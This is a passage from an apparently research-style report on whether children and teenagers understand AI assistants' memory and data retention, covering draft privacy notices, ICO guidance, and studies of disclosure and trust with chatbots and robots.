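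A company could require parents to pass a quiz before they consent. That would prevent some uninformed consent, but it would also exclude some families, perhaps more of those with less-educated parents. In the experiment, 11.8% of parents with a high school education or less passed at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree, though the study was too small for a firm comparison of these groups. It might be better to use the quiz to find the sentences that parents misunderstand and rewrite them.

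### The ICO's advice and its evidence

The ICO's *Designing data transparency for children* (2021) advises online services to:

- be creative with format, without putting style over substance
- involve children throughout the design process
- be realistic about how much children and parents know
- break privacy information up and present it where it is relevant
- make room for parents and children to talk about it
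- put it where children will come across it

Most of this suits a memory notice. The advice to break information up is especially useful, because a child deleting a chat needs to know what will remain after deletion and doesn't need the rules on advertising. The ICO also praised a design called Ollee for its "I don't understand" button. In a chat, that button could bring up a simpler version of the notice, written in advance, and the company could count how often children of each age pressed it.

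The evidence behind the recommendations is weaker. The ICO invited organizations to submit designs and received 21 responses, which its staff, members of an advisory panel and a design agency reviewed against the principles in the ICO's code. Some of the designers had consulted children, as the bank Revolut did for its children's privacy policy, but the reviewers did not compare how well children understood the designs. The only measured effect in the report was that labels giving the expected reading time increased clicks on privacy information by 105%. The participants in that test were adults, a limitation the ICO acknowledged, and clicks do not show that people understood the information. The ICO called for measures of comprehension.

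The ICO's later guidance on timing, *Find the best moments to engage children with privacy information*, tells designers to look for moments when a service uses personalization, adds a feature or deletes an account. It warns them not to squeeze several decisions together or bury information in sub-menus. The guidance cites no trials. Its advice fits what the five children in the workshop said about repeated prompts and extra steps, but this shows only that experienced designers and a few children agree. The ICO leaves the testing to companies. Its checklist in *Meet children's needs as they change over time* asks whether they have tested their designs with children "to check they find them easily and understand them."

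The ICO also warns that icons can mislead. Dempsey and colleagues cite research in which some children thought a skull and crossbones meant "pirate food." A trash can icon may be just as misleading on a button that deletes a chat but leaves a saved memory in place.

### A notice for an 8-year-old

Suppose a company makes an assistant for children, with memory that works much like ChatGPT's. Before the first chat, it could show or read out this:

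> This program can use what you say today when you chat another day. The company that made it keeps your chats. Sometimes people who work there can read them. Closing a chat does not delete it. If you want something deleted, you can ask a grown-up you trust to help.

The first sentence is true as long as memory is on. It uses "can" instead of "will" because the assistant won't retrieve everything, and avoids "may" because that could sound like permission. It also uses "this program" where many designers would write "I," because a child who hears a friendly "I" may expect the program to keep secrets as a friend would.

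The second and third sentences are there because children in the Scottish study of smart speakers mostly didn't know that company staff could review what they said. Both are accurate for a company with OpenAI's practices. They leave out why staff may look, so a child might imagine someone reading along all day. If testing showed that children took it that way, it would be fair to add "sometimes, to fix problems or keep people safe".

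The fourth sentence corrects the belief that a new chat starts from nothing. The last sentence is true only because its promise is so limited. The grown-up may have to delete both the chat and a saved memory, and the company may keep a copy for a while. Those details belong in a separate notice for the adult. The phrase "a grown-up you trust" is there because a child may want to delete something about a parent.

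Five sentences may be too many for a child who is waiting to play. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with two or three main points and putting the rest behind a "Learn more" button. A shorter notice would keep the first two sentences, particularly if it is spoken.

### A notice for a 14-year-old

A teenager who uses ChatGPT without a linked parent could see this the first time it saves something about her:

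> Memory is on, so ChatGPT can use things from your past chats when it answers you. It can save things about you without being asked. OpenAI keeps your chats until you delete them, and people who work for OpenAI can sometimes read them. If you delete a chat, a memory that came from it may stay, so it helps to check the saved memories too. Turning memory off doesn't delete your chats. After you delete something, a copy can stay for 30 days or longer.

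The first sentence is accurate but incomplete, because ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps. The second corrects the idea that an assistant remembers only what users ask it to remember. In the third, "people working for OpenAI" includes both contractors and staff.

The fourth sentence needs "may" because deleting a chat doesn't delete a saved memory, but it does remove that chat as a source for chat-history memory. Checking her memories is useful but can't guarantee anything, since the memory summary may be incomplete.

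The fifth sentence specifies "your chats" because the shorter "Turning memory off doesn't delete anything" would be false for some accounts, where turning off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion. The sentence still omits the safety summaries that ChatGPT may use even with memory off. A good place to mention these is beside the switch, where a teenager who has written about hurting herself would see the notice just as she might assume that nothing carries over.

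The last sentence is deliberately loose. "Within 30 days" would sound more precise, but OpenAI's exceptions would turn it into a broken promise.

Even a carefully checked notice can be false for some accounts. If a parent has turned memory off, for example, the notice's first sentence is wrong. The software should therefore choose wording that matches each account's settings, and the company should recheck the wording whenever the settings or the rules change.

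### When a simple sentence becomes false

The notice "I will forget this" is almost certain to mislead children, even though it is short, friendly and uses only words a 6-year-old knows. At best, the assistant stops using the information while the original chat remains.

These sentences go wrong in similar ways under ChatGPT's current rules.

| Simple but false | What it gets wrong | Short and true |
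|---|---|---|
| I will forget this. | The chat still exists. | I will try not to mention this. It is still in your chat. |
| I only remember what you ask me to. | The system saves things on its own. | I can save things without being asked. |
| Only you can see your chats. | Staff and contractors can see them in some cases. | People at the company can sometimes read your chats. |
| Your chats disappear after 30 days. | The 30 days begin when someone deletes the chat. | Your chats stay until you delete them. |
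| Memory is off, so nothing is saved. | Ordinary chats stay in the history. | Memory is off, but your chats are still saved. |

The true versions are hardly longer than the false ones, so reading level isn't a good excuse for a false sentence on these points. Exceptions are harder to simplify. An 8-year-old probably can't make much use of the difference between a chat OpenAI has deleted and one it has separated from her account. A company can leave that difference out of her notice, as long as it doesn't promise that everything will be gone.

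### A test that asks about tomorrow

A child can repeat "the company keeps your chats" without understanding what follows from it. A researcher could test her understanding better by asking her to predict what information the assistant could still have the next day. To avoid collecting personal information, the researcher could tell her about an invented girl, Mia, and act out Mia's chats on a test account with memory on.

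On Monday, Mia tells the assistant that her dog is called Biscuit and closes the chat. In another chat she mentions that she was sick on the school bus. The system saves a memory of this, and Mia deletes the chat but not the memory. In a third, she says that she failed a math test, then asks the assistant to forget it. She leaves that chat in her history. She never mentions her brother's name. The child reads or hears one of the notices and answers five questions about Tuesday, when Mia opens a new chat:

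1. Could the assistant know the dog's name?
2. Could it know that Mia was sick on the bus?
3. Could it know her brother's name?
4. Could the company still have what she said about the math test?
5. If the assistant doesn't mention the dog, does that mean the company has deleted the dog's name?

The correct answers are yes, yes, no, yes and no. A child who thinks that every new chat starts from nothing will get the first two wrong. One who thinks that an assistant forgets on request will probably miss the fourth. Children who think the computer knows everything will get the question about the brother wrong. A child who guessed would get all five right about 3% of the time.

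On Tuesday, the child and the researcher could open the new chat together, then look at the saved memories and the chat history. The researcher should score the predictions against those records and the company's published rules, not against the assistant's reply, because the reply may leave something out. A second story a week later would show whether the learning lasted, which the experiment with parents did not measure.

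To compare notices, the researcher would randomly assign each child to see one notice or none. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% would take roughly 100 children per group, about twice as many as in each group of parents. Eight-year-olds and 14-year-olds would need separate trials, with the notice and questions read aloud to the younger children. The researcher should also ask some children to explain their answers, since a child could say "yes" to the question about the bus because she thinks the driver told the assistant.

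## Whether better understanding changes what children reveal

A child can know exactly what an assistant keeps and still tell it the same things as before. She may have forgotten what she learned by the time she types, or she may want the help more than she minds the record. Researchers therefore have to measure what children reveal separately from what they understand. The few who have measured both in the same children studied robots, video sharing and companies' requests for data.

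### What minors tell assistants now

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Of the 1,539 who had used an AI assistant or companion chatbot, 32% had shared personal or sensitive information with it. The figure is 37% if names and birth dates are counted, though some children may have typed those only to register. One in five users had shared photos of themselves or their friends, and 12% had shared things they had told nobody else, "like secrets." Rates were similar across the age range.

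The 32% is probably too low as a measure of what children reveal, because the list they chose from included photos, secrets, addresses and the name of their school, but not health or feelings. In answer to a different question, 33% of users said they had asked for advice about physical health, 20% about mental health or wellbeing, and 22% said they had chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives. A girl who asks ChatGPT why she feels sick every morning before school has told it something sensitive, but she might not have chosen any item on the list.

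The survey has other limits. The researchers recruited children through parents who had signed up to an online survey panel. They matched the sample to the population on age, region and similar characteristics, but families who join panels may differ in other ways. Children reported their own behaviour, and may have adjusted their answers if they were hiding something from a parent. A child who had shared one photo counted the same as a child who had shared hundreds. The published questions don't cover memory, so the survey can't show whether children who know about it share less.

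Children can sound much more guarded about companies. For *Digital Literacy and Personal Data Protection in Childhood*, Neira-Placer, Feijoo and Fernández-Gómez (2025) interviewed 35 Spanish children aged 10 to 14 about their dealings with brands online. Most were reluctant to give personal information because they distrusted the brands. The same child might refuse to fill in a brand's form but describe her week to a chatbot, because asking for help doesn't feel like handing over data.

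### Privacy literacy and rewards

The best evidence comes from measuring what children actually disclose, not just what they say they would. Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel (2021) did this in *Children's perceptions of fairness in a data disclosure context*, an experiment with 496 children aged 9 to 13. Children with more privacy literacy disclosed less, but offering some children a reward for their data partly offset this effect. The more literate children thought it fairer for a company to collect data if it gave something in return, and children who thought the collection fairer disclosed more.

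This result conflicts with the expectation that knowledge makes children more careful. A child who doesn't know that her data are valuable has no reason to think about what she should get in return. Once she knows, she can decide that a reward is worth it. She might be right, but a company that wants children's data could exploit this by teaching them about privacy and then offering them a prize.

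### A video, a quiz and a YouTube clip

Andrews, Walker and Kees (2019), in *Children and Online Privacy Protection*, randomly assigned 513 American children and teenagers to watch a 77-second educational video, take a seven-question true-or-false quiz, or do neither. The participants were split equally among ages 6 to 7, 8 to 12 and 13 to 15. The quiz covered the same facts as the video and explained the right answer after each question. A question on retention asked whether posts, likes and shares "will go away," and the correct answer was false.

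Each participant then watched a YouTube clip that a parent had chosen and said whether they would like to share it and with whom. Afterward they rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with five statements about online safety. The last row of the table combines the two rows above it.

| | No lesson | Video | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the safety statements | 5.46 | 5.84 | 6.21 |
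| Would share the clip | 84% | 72% | 75% |
| Of those, would share it with everyone | 38.3% | 30.0% | 44.8% |
| Of the whole group, would share it with everyone | 32% | 22% | 34% |

The quiz improved beliefs the most, raising the average by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, compared with a third for the video. Both lessons also made participants less willing to share the clip. The odds of being willing to share were 2.0 times as high for participants who had no lesson as for those who had the video (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.55), and 1.8 times as high as for those who had the quiz (1.02 to 3.02). The interval for the quiz only just excludes no effect.

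In the last row, the quiz did no better than no lesson, as about a third of each group would have shared the clip with everyone. The quiz seems to have put off some participants who would have shared with a smaller audience, but not those willing to share with everyone. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the video conveyed the importance of limiting the audience more vividly, since it showed mice carrying off and storing a child's cookie crumbs. If so, the quiz, which taught children the most facts, was less effective than the video at changing the choice that mattered most, whether to share with everyone.

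The same gap between beliefs and choices appears across age groups. Children aged 13 to 15 had the safest beliefs and were less willing to share than those aged 8 to 12. But among those who would share, 47.2% of the oldest group chose "everyone," compared with 31.9% of the youngest. Andrews and colleagues suspect overconfidence, though older children may also have more people to share with.

The experiment doesn't quite show that children whose parents restrict YouTube have more accurate safety beliefs, though it has also been cited as evidence for this. The published comparison is between age groups among participants who reported such restrictions, and those aged 13 to 15 scored higher than those aged 6 to 7. Andrews and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of participants with and without restrictions.

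The study's main weakness as evidence about an assistant's memory is what it measured. A clip picked by a parent reveals almost nothing about the child, so sharing it is hardly self-disclosure. Nobody sent the clip, and stated willingness is weak evidence of what children would share, because people's intentions about privacy can differ from their behavior (the privacy paradox). The safety statements also repeated phrases from the lessons, such as "third-party shadows," so part of the rise in scores may come from children remembering wording they had heard a few minutes earlier.

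### Why a child may know and share anyway

Knowledge can't affect a decision if it doesn't come to mind. Andrews and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Brucks, Armstrong and Goldberg taught 9- and 10-year-olds about advertising. The children who knew more argued back against commercials only if a short quiz had reminded them of what they knew. A retention disclosure shown when an account is set up has the same problem, because children usually start confiding later, possibly months later. Among the Australian children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, only 9% began the first time they used it, while 34% began after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times.

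Children may also fail to see that a rule applies. In *Agents presenting themselves as Strangers during Privacy Permission Requests*, Zwart (2021) had 79 Dutch-speaking children aged 8 to 12 talk for five minutes with either Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face, or a Google Home Mini speaker. The device asked permission to collect the child's name, a phone number and the brand of computer at home, and to access the child's contacts. Each time, it explained what the information was for.

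Almost all of the 60 children in the analysis agreed to give their names, yet 27% said afterward that they had given out no personal information. A child who doesn't think of her name as personal information can firmly believe in the rule "never share personal information" and still break it by giving her name.

Zwart also tested whether children's wariness of strangers could make them more careful with a company. In half of the conditions, the device changed its voice when it asked for information, and the robot also changed its face, so that a stranger seemed to be asking. On a scale from 1 (always refused) to 4 (always agreed), children scored an average of 2.21 with the stranger and 2.45 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also weak because Zwart removed children who hadn't recognized the change, which left only six in one of the four groups.

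Understanding also did not predict disclosure. Children who remembered more about what the information was for were no less likely to provide it (r = −0.036, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). With 60 children, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so understanding could still modestly reduce disclosure. Some children would have given a phone number if they had known one, so their scores make them look more cautious than they were. The study tested almost nothing about retention. The questionnaire included the statement that information "is saved for 30 days before it gets deleted," but only as a false item to keep children alert, and it did not count toward their scores.

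AI assistants have a built-in reward for disclosure, like the one Desimpelaere and colleagues added to their experiment. A child who explains exactly which step of a math problem is confusing gets a more useful explanation. An adult interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what disabled people tell AI assistants, advised sharing as much as possible within reason, because "that's the only way they can really help you." This view of how assistants work is accurate, and children who understand personalization well are more likely to reach it, so better understanding could lead them to reveal more.

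MediaSmarts' *Techniques for literacy* lists three ways people respond when they learn about online surveillance: they carry on as before, they limit what they search for and post, or they use tools that protect their privacy. The third is the best outcome for many users of assistants, since a temporary chat would let a teenager ask her question without creating a memory. But she has to know that the tool exists and have access to it. If she knows only that the assistant keeps what she tells it, she can either carry on or stop asking.

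### From seeing a notice to acting on it

A notice can change what a teenager reveals only if she sees it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and decides to act on it. Some teenagers drop out at each step, so the final effect can be very small even if no single step loses a large share of them.

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose 1,000 teenagers would each tell an assistant something they later wish it hadn't kept. In one case, they come across the notice while setting up the app. In the other, a researcher shows them the notice and watches what they type a few minutes later.

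| Invented example | Notice at setup | Notice in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise reveal it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See the notice | 600 (60%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Understand it | 300 (50% of those) | 800 (80%) |
| Recall it while typing | 120 (40%) | 760 (95%) |
| Hold back because of it | 36 (30%) | 228 (30%) |

The same notice prevents 23% of disclosures in the study but under 4% at home, even though the same proportion act on what they remember in both settings. The assumption that half would understand is also optimistic, because fewer than half of the American parents who read KidsZone's privacy policy passed a quiz on it at the first attempt.

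Improving the wording so that 80% understand would raise the number at home from 36 to about 58. Showing the notice while the teenager types, so that 95% of those who understand it have it in mind, would raise the number to about 86. But if the notice appeared so often that only 30% still noticed it, the number would fall to 43.

Small effects are also easy to miss. If 30% of teenagers would reveal something sensitive without the notice, showing it at setup would reduce this to about 29%. An experiment would need around 28,000 teenagers in each group to detect that difference reliably, compared with about 650 for the stronger effect in the study. A company that tested its welcome screen on a few hundred users would therefore learn very little from seeing no change.

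In the table, teenagers who misunderstand the notice are assumed to behave as if they had never seen it. This may overstate the notice's benefit. At setup, 300 of the 1,000 teenagers see the notice and misunderstand it. If one in ten of those took it as a promise that the assistant forgets, and revealed something extra as a result, the 30 additional disclosures would almost cancel out the 36 that the notice prevented.

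### Whether withholding makes children safer

In their commentary *Teaching privacy*, Finkelhor, Jones and Mitchell (2021), who study crimes against children, argue that privacy lessons are a poor way to keep young people safe online. They challenge the assumption made so far that revealing less counts as success.

Their central objection is that general privacy rules have little to do with the most serious dangers. Much sexual exploitation, even online, involves someone the young person already knows, so a rule against giving personal details to strangers does little to prevent it. They cite studies that found no association between sharing information online and receiving sexual solicitations. They argue that it would be more useful to teach young people to recognize inappropriate requests, and to give priority to the dangers of sexual exploitation and bullying.

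They also object that messages such as "Someone could be listening" don't identify who is listening or what harm might follow. A teenager could respond by hiding her messages from her parents, which does nothing to prevent identity theft. Exaggerated warnings may make her dismiss adults' advice altogether, and a strong password may give her a false sense of security. A young person who ignores a privacy lesson may also have understood it and disagreed.

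In one experiment, Desimpelaere and colleagues found that children with more privacy literacy disclosed less. In another, Andrews and colleagues' lessons reduced at least the willingness to share. These results count against the idea that children ignore privacy lessons. But neither experiment measured whether anyone was safer afterward, so Finkelhor and colleagues could accept both results and still think schools should spend the time on something else.

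A notice about an assistant's memory avoids some of Finkelhor and colleagues' criticisms. It takes a few seconds, concerns one product, and can state who keeps the information and how to remove it. It can also be worthwhile without preventing a crime. A 13-year-old may not want an assistant to mention her parents' divorce while her friends are looking at the screen, and she can't act on that preference unless she knows that it might. Finkelhor and colleagues accept that privacy may have value apart from safety, though they think that teaching it for its own sake needs more work.

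Less disclosure can be the wrong goal. One in five of the Australian users had sought advice about mental health or wellbeing. If a notice made some of them stop asking and they told nobody else, average self-disclosure would fall, and those children could be worse off. A researcher who counted only disclosures would record this as a success. It would be better to ask whether children withheld what they would regret having stored and still asked for help when they needed it.

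### How a conversation differs from a form

Desimpelaere and colleagues measured what children disclosed when a company asked for their data. A form lists each item it requests, so a child can leave a box empty or enter something false. In a conversation, children usually volunteer personal details while asking for something else. Several children in Zwart's experiment told the device things it hadn't asked for, including that they were being bullied at school or felt insecure about a medical diagnosis. The disclosure score covered only the four official requests, so it left out these details, which were far more sensitive than a computer brand.

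The tactics that protect a child on a form would also work less well with an assistant. A false birth date on a form may not harm her, but a false symptom in a question about her health gets her the wrong advice, and it may affect later answers if the assistant saves it. Leaving something out causes a similar problem when the thing she would rather not reveal is the reason she is asking.

What a chatbot says also affects how much people reveal. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a three-week study by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot that disclosed things about itself led users to make deeper disclosures. A form can't do this, so a lesson about forms wouldn't prepare a child for it.

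Persistent memory also encourages disclosure. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) used a language model to simulate 300 users, with personal details taken from American census records, and had each one talk to an assistant over 80 sessions. The assistant could consult its memory of earlier sessions in some runs but not in others. The simulated users disclosed at nearly the same rate with and without memory in the first session, when there was nothing yet to remember, and in their opening messages in later sessions. After the assistant had replied in those later sessions, 18.5% of users' messages gave away a specific personal detail when it had memory, compared with 12.1% when it did not.

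Most of the extra disclosures came when users confirmed something the assistant had assumed. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant gives advice that assumes they do shift work. The user agrees and adds a detail, which also goes into memory, even though the assistant never asked a question that the user could refuse to answer.

Refusing didn't help much either. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those who had it, and after a refusal, the model's guesses shifted toward the sensitive answer. Users who corrected a wrong guess revealed the truth, while uncorrected wrong guesses tended to stay in the record.

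A simulated user can't feel embarrassed or decide to close the app, so these percentages don't estimate what people do. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants, whom they told not to state any of the personal details under study. For all eight, the model still inferred more new details when memory was on. The pilot was tiny and included no minors, but it casts doubt on any lesson that amounts to "don't tell it personal things," because these participants were presumably trying to follow that instruction.

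Findings on how children respond when companies ask for their data apply only partly to AI assistants. They suggest that children who understand more will hold some things back, but that this effect will weaken when children get something in return. The effect will probably be smaller in a conversation that continues for months, where children have to recognize for themselves that they are revealing something.

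### Telling people that a chatbot will or won't remember

The most direct test would notify some minors that an assistant remembers and others that it doesn't, then compare what they reveal. No such experiment is known. The closest one with adults is reported in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025).

In one study, 127 American adults talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. For 64 participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember what they shared, and in the second session they saw the first conversation above the new one. For the other 63, it introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember. The chatbot asked about hobbies and tastes in one session and about loneliness and lost relationships in the other, and half of the participants started with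 each topic.

The promise to forget made participants more comfortable only when the questions about loneliness came first. In that case, they rated their comfort at 5.92 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.20 with the companion. When they had already chatted about hobbies, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Those who began with hobbies also wanted more to keep talking to the companion. So a chatbot that remembers might put people off at first but appeal to them more once they have talked about something harmless. These participants were adults, but children tend to follow a similar order, starting with homework and moving on to personal matters later.

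What participants revealed changed less clearly than how they felt. In the sessions about loneliness, they wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. Their ratings of their own honesty were nearly identical. Word counts are a poor measure of disclosure because a person can write a long answer that reveals nothing personal. One participant who talked to the companion avoided "names or saying anything identifiable," but the researchers did not examine the content of the answers, so they could not tell how many others did the same.

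The experiment also can't isolate the effect of memory, because the two chatbots differed in whether they posed as a friend or a stranger, what benefits they promised and what appeared on the screen. A better test would keep the chatbot's character the same and change only one sentence about memory. It would also need to last longer than two chats of about four minutes each. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), for example, followed 24 university students through ten daily sessions with an AI agent. With minors, researchers could use prepared stories and ask participants to type what the character would type, so that nobody had to reveal a real secret, but this would again measure something other than real disclosure.

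Cox and colleagues logged every message in the conversations with the stranger chatbot, partly for technical debugging and partly to count words, although they did not read the content. Participants felt more comfortable because of a statement about what the chatbot would remember, even though their messages were being stored. A company could make a 14-year-old feel more comfortable in the same way without deleting anything.

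## Whether better understanding changes how children trust an assistant

A child who trusts an assistant may believe that its answers are right, that it means well, or that what she tells it will stay private. She can hold one of these beliefs without the others. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 16-year-old in Shanghai who said that if she was unsure of a question and a chatbot contradicted her choice, "I'll definitely believe it." But she avoided telling chatbots much about herself, because one that understood her well enough "might eventually influence my emotions."

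A retention disclosure mainly affects whether a child trusts the assistant with private information, but her reaction may spread to other kinds of trust. If she feels that the assistant hid its memory from her, she may stop believing that it means well, and then stop believing its answers. Some of this distrust would be reasonable, since a mistaken saved memory can make a personalized answer wrong, and a company that trains models on her chats has its own interests. But the fact that the company stores the conversation is no reason to reject a correct explanation of fractions.

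Privacy also differs from the other two because it depends on a company that the child never talks to. Zwart cites research in which children trusted companies until about age 12, and suggests this may be because children can't see them.

Young children trust different sources for different things. In one experiment in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, 80 children heard a voice assistant and a woman answer the same questions. The older children were more inclined to believe the assistant about facts and the woman about her friend. In the other experiment, children chose whom to ask, and their views of what each source could know did not predict their choice. Children's ideas of how an assistant works may therefore affect their trust less than one would expect.

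### Telling children what a robot lacks

The most direct experiments on explanation and trust used robots. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged 8 to 9 spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. Half of the children heard what the robot could not do. For example, after Nao asked for a child's favorite color, the experimenter explained that "machines don't like or dislike anything." The other half heard facts unrelated to the robot, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to both groups.

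Hearing 14 times that Nao was only a machine greatly reduced children's belief that it could think, choose and feel, from an average of 3.53 out of 5 to 1.60. Trust fell much less, from 4.33 to 3.89, or a little over half a standard deviation, so children still trusted Nao a good deal. Closeness was 3.89 among children who didn't hear the explanations and 3.75 among those who did, a difference that could be due to chance.

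It is unclear which kind of trust fell, because the experiment combines children's answers to four statements into one score. In *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, a separate paper on their questionnaires, van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) define trust as the belief that someone is benevolent and honest. But one of the four statements, that Nao "can keep one of my secrets," is about privacy. Children who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, perhaps because 8-year-olds don't separate these beliefs, or because the statements were too similar.

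None of the 14 explanations mentioned recording or memory. A secret told to Nao could have reached the experimenter and an assistant who was controlling the robot from elsewhere in the room, but most children hadn't noticed that someone was controlling it. Nobody had told them about this good reason not to tell Nao secrets, so their lower trust was not clearly more accurate.

One of the questionnaires counts agreement that "Nao remembers that we just talked to each other" as a sign that the child sees the robot as human. This would also be a problem in a study of assistants, because a child who said the same of ChatGPT might simply have understood its memory.

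Van Straten and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in trust. The children may have thought Nao less kind and honest once they knew what it was, or they may have felt that it had kept something from them, since they learned this from the experimenter. The second explanation matters for retention disclosure because a child who learns about an assistant's memory from a teacher could also feel that the assistant had been hiding it.

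Two later experiments from the University of Amsterdam provide evidence on this. In *The wizard and I* (2022), some children could see that a person was operating the robot. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children that it was a machine without human capacities.

| Experiment | Children | Source of the information | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Straten and colleagues | 144, aged 8 to 9 | An adult | Fell | No clear change |
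| *The wizard and I* | 168, aged 7 to 10 | Openly operating the robot | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Transparent robots* | 276, aged 8 to 10 | The robot | Fell | Fell |

Children also lost trust in a robot that was honest about having no feelings, and they felt somewhat less close to it. This suggests that they didn't trust Nao less only because it seemed to be hiding something. An assistant that explains its own memory might have the same problem, though telling a child that it keeps her chats is very different from telling her that it has no feelings.

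The 2022 result is probably more relevant to privacy, because an operator, like a company employee, is a person behind the machine. Seeing the operator made children think of the robot as less independent and less human, but had no clear effect on trust. With about 84 children in each group, the experiment would very probably have detected a fall as large as the one in 2020. The children may not have considered that the operator could hear them, or may not have minded an adult they could see.

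Earlier studies also found that explaining how a robot works changed little. Van Straten and colleagues describe two of them. In one, children still felt companionship toward a robot after researchers explained its technology and let them control it. In the other, children credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching someone program it. Van Straten and colleagues suspect that their own explanations worked because they addressed thought and emotion directly. By the same reasoning, a lesson on databases may do little to change whether a child trusts an assistant to keep secrets, while a sentence about who can read her chats might do more.

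Ratings can also miss changes in behavior. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 adults played Connect 4 with advice from a robot that a person controlled. The robot told some players this, told others that it was fully autonomous, and told the rest nothing. The groups differed in how willing they were to follow its advice, but not reliably in how they rated it. The paper also cites a study in which children thought a robot less intelligent after finding out that a person had controlled it, which suggests that learning who controls a machine can affect trust in its abilities.

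### What teenagers trust chatbots to do

Qiu and colleagues surveyed 152 students who had used chatbots. The students attended three schools in Shanghai and were just under 16 on average. The researchers expected students with more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, to trust chatbots more, but found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance (r = 0.10). With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.25.

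The students had rated their own literacy, and in follow-up interviews with 15 of them, aged 16 to 19, most thought they understood AI well. When asked how it worked, they could say only things like "it can chat." The survey therefore shows more about the link between trust and confidence than about the effect of real understanding. One 18-year-old thought she might trust AI more if she understood its logic better, so better understanding won't necessarily make teenagers warier.

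The students' average trust score was about 36, the midpoint of a scale from 12 to 60, though Qiu and colleagues describe their trust as relatively high. The scale adds together beliefs about competence, good intentions, dependability and risk, so a student who trusted a chatbot's answers but little else would get a middling total. In the interviews, trust was mostly about schoolwork. Fourteen of the 15 students interviewed had received poor answers, including invented references, but they usually reworded the question and carried on. Some talked to chatbots about their feelings but described these conversations as superficial.

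Trust in whoever receives the data may matter more for disclosure. In *Predicting adolescents' willingness to disclose personal information to a commercial website*, Heirman, Walrave and colleagues (2013) tested a model in which willingness to disclose depends on trust. This fits Desimpelaere and colleagues' finding that children disclosed more when they thought the data collection was fair. Unlike most shopping websites, an assistant may help a teenager with her homework before asking about her life. Its good answers can earn her trust, which she may then extend to the company that stores what she says.

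### Why memory can feel like understanding

Knowing about an assistant's memory may make young people trust it less, but memory can also bring people closer to an assistant, because a listener who remembers seems to care. Jarin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of people's experiences with ChatGPT's memory whose title, *Relational gains, privacy strains*, reflects this conflict.

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American adults who had found a chatbot empathic. Participants took it as a sign of understanding when a chatbot remembered details they had shared. One woman had talked to a chatbot about her father's death, and it used their earlier conversations to explain why her feelings made sense. Almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. The proportion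 would probably be lower among users in general, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived a chatbot as empathic.

Nearly all of them also said that the empathy was only simulated, yet they confided in the chatbot. One man found it easier to confide because he felt less embarrassed in front of a computer program. The Dutch experiments tried to change trust by correcting children's ideas that a robot is like a human. If teenagers resemble these adults, such a correction might leave much of their self-disclosure unchanged, because they can feel understood by something they know is a machine.

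People who use companion chatbots describe a stronger effect. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one user said, "It feels like he is a real person," and another felt that a character had really lived through their shared stories. These users distinguished between a companion that used what it remembered and one that only said it remembered. Poor timing could also break the illusion, as when a companion in one role-play abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a remembered fear of thunder.

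*MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a more controlled study of a chatbot for managing stress. Some participants used the chatbot with a memory that drew on data from a wearable ring, and 41% of them praised the memory or its use of their data. This group also tended to feel more understood than participants without the memory, but the difference could be due to chance. Memory may therefore make a chatbot feel more personal without reliably making people feel understood.

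These findings complicate the design of a notice, because the sentence "ChatGPT can use things from your past chats" is both a warning and an advertisement. A 14-year-old who is tired of explaining her family to new people might understand the sentence perfectly well and decide that she has finally found someone she won't have to keep explaining things to.

### When a notice reassures too much

A notice can raise trust more than it should, even if every sentence in it is true. "You can delete your memories at any time" is accurate for a teenager who controls her own ChatGPT settings. But if she takes it to mean that deleting a memory also deletes the chat it came from, she will wrongly trust that the chat is gone.

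There is some evidence that people are open to this kind of reassurance. A promise to forget made some adults in Cox and colleagues' experiment more comfortable, but nobody asked them what they thought the researchers kept, so we don't know whether the promise changed their beliefs about storage. A few participants in Cao and colleagues' study made a more direct error, assuming that a chatbot designed to be empathic would protect their data better. One expected its makers to treat "user security as a high-priority feature," although a chatbot's kind tone doesn't indicate who can read the transcript.

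Other adults are harder to reassure. One of Cao and colleagues' participants would believe a promise of deletion only if an independent organization had checked it, and some of the American women interviewed about generative AI had similar doubts. Reassurance is likely to affect people most when they have no view of the company yet. Many children are probably in that position, since those in the British and Scottish studies knew little about what companies could see.

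### When a frank notice puts a teenager off

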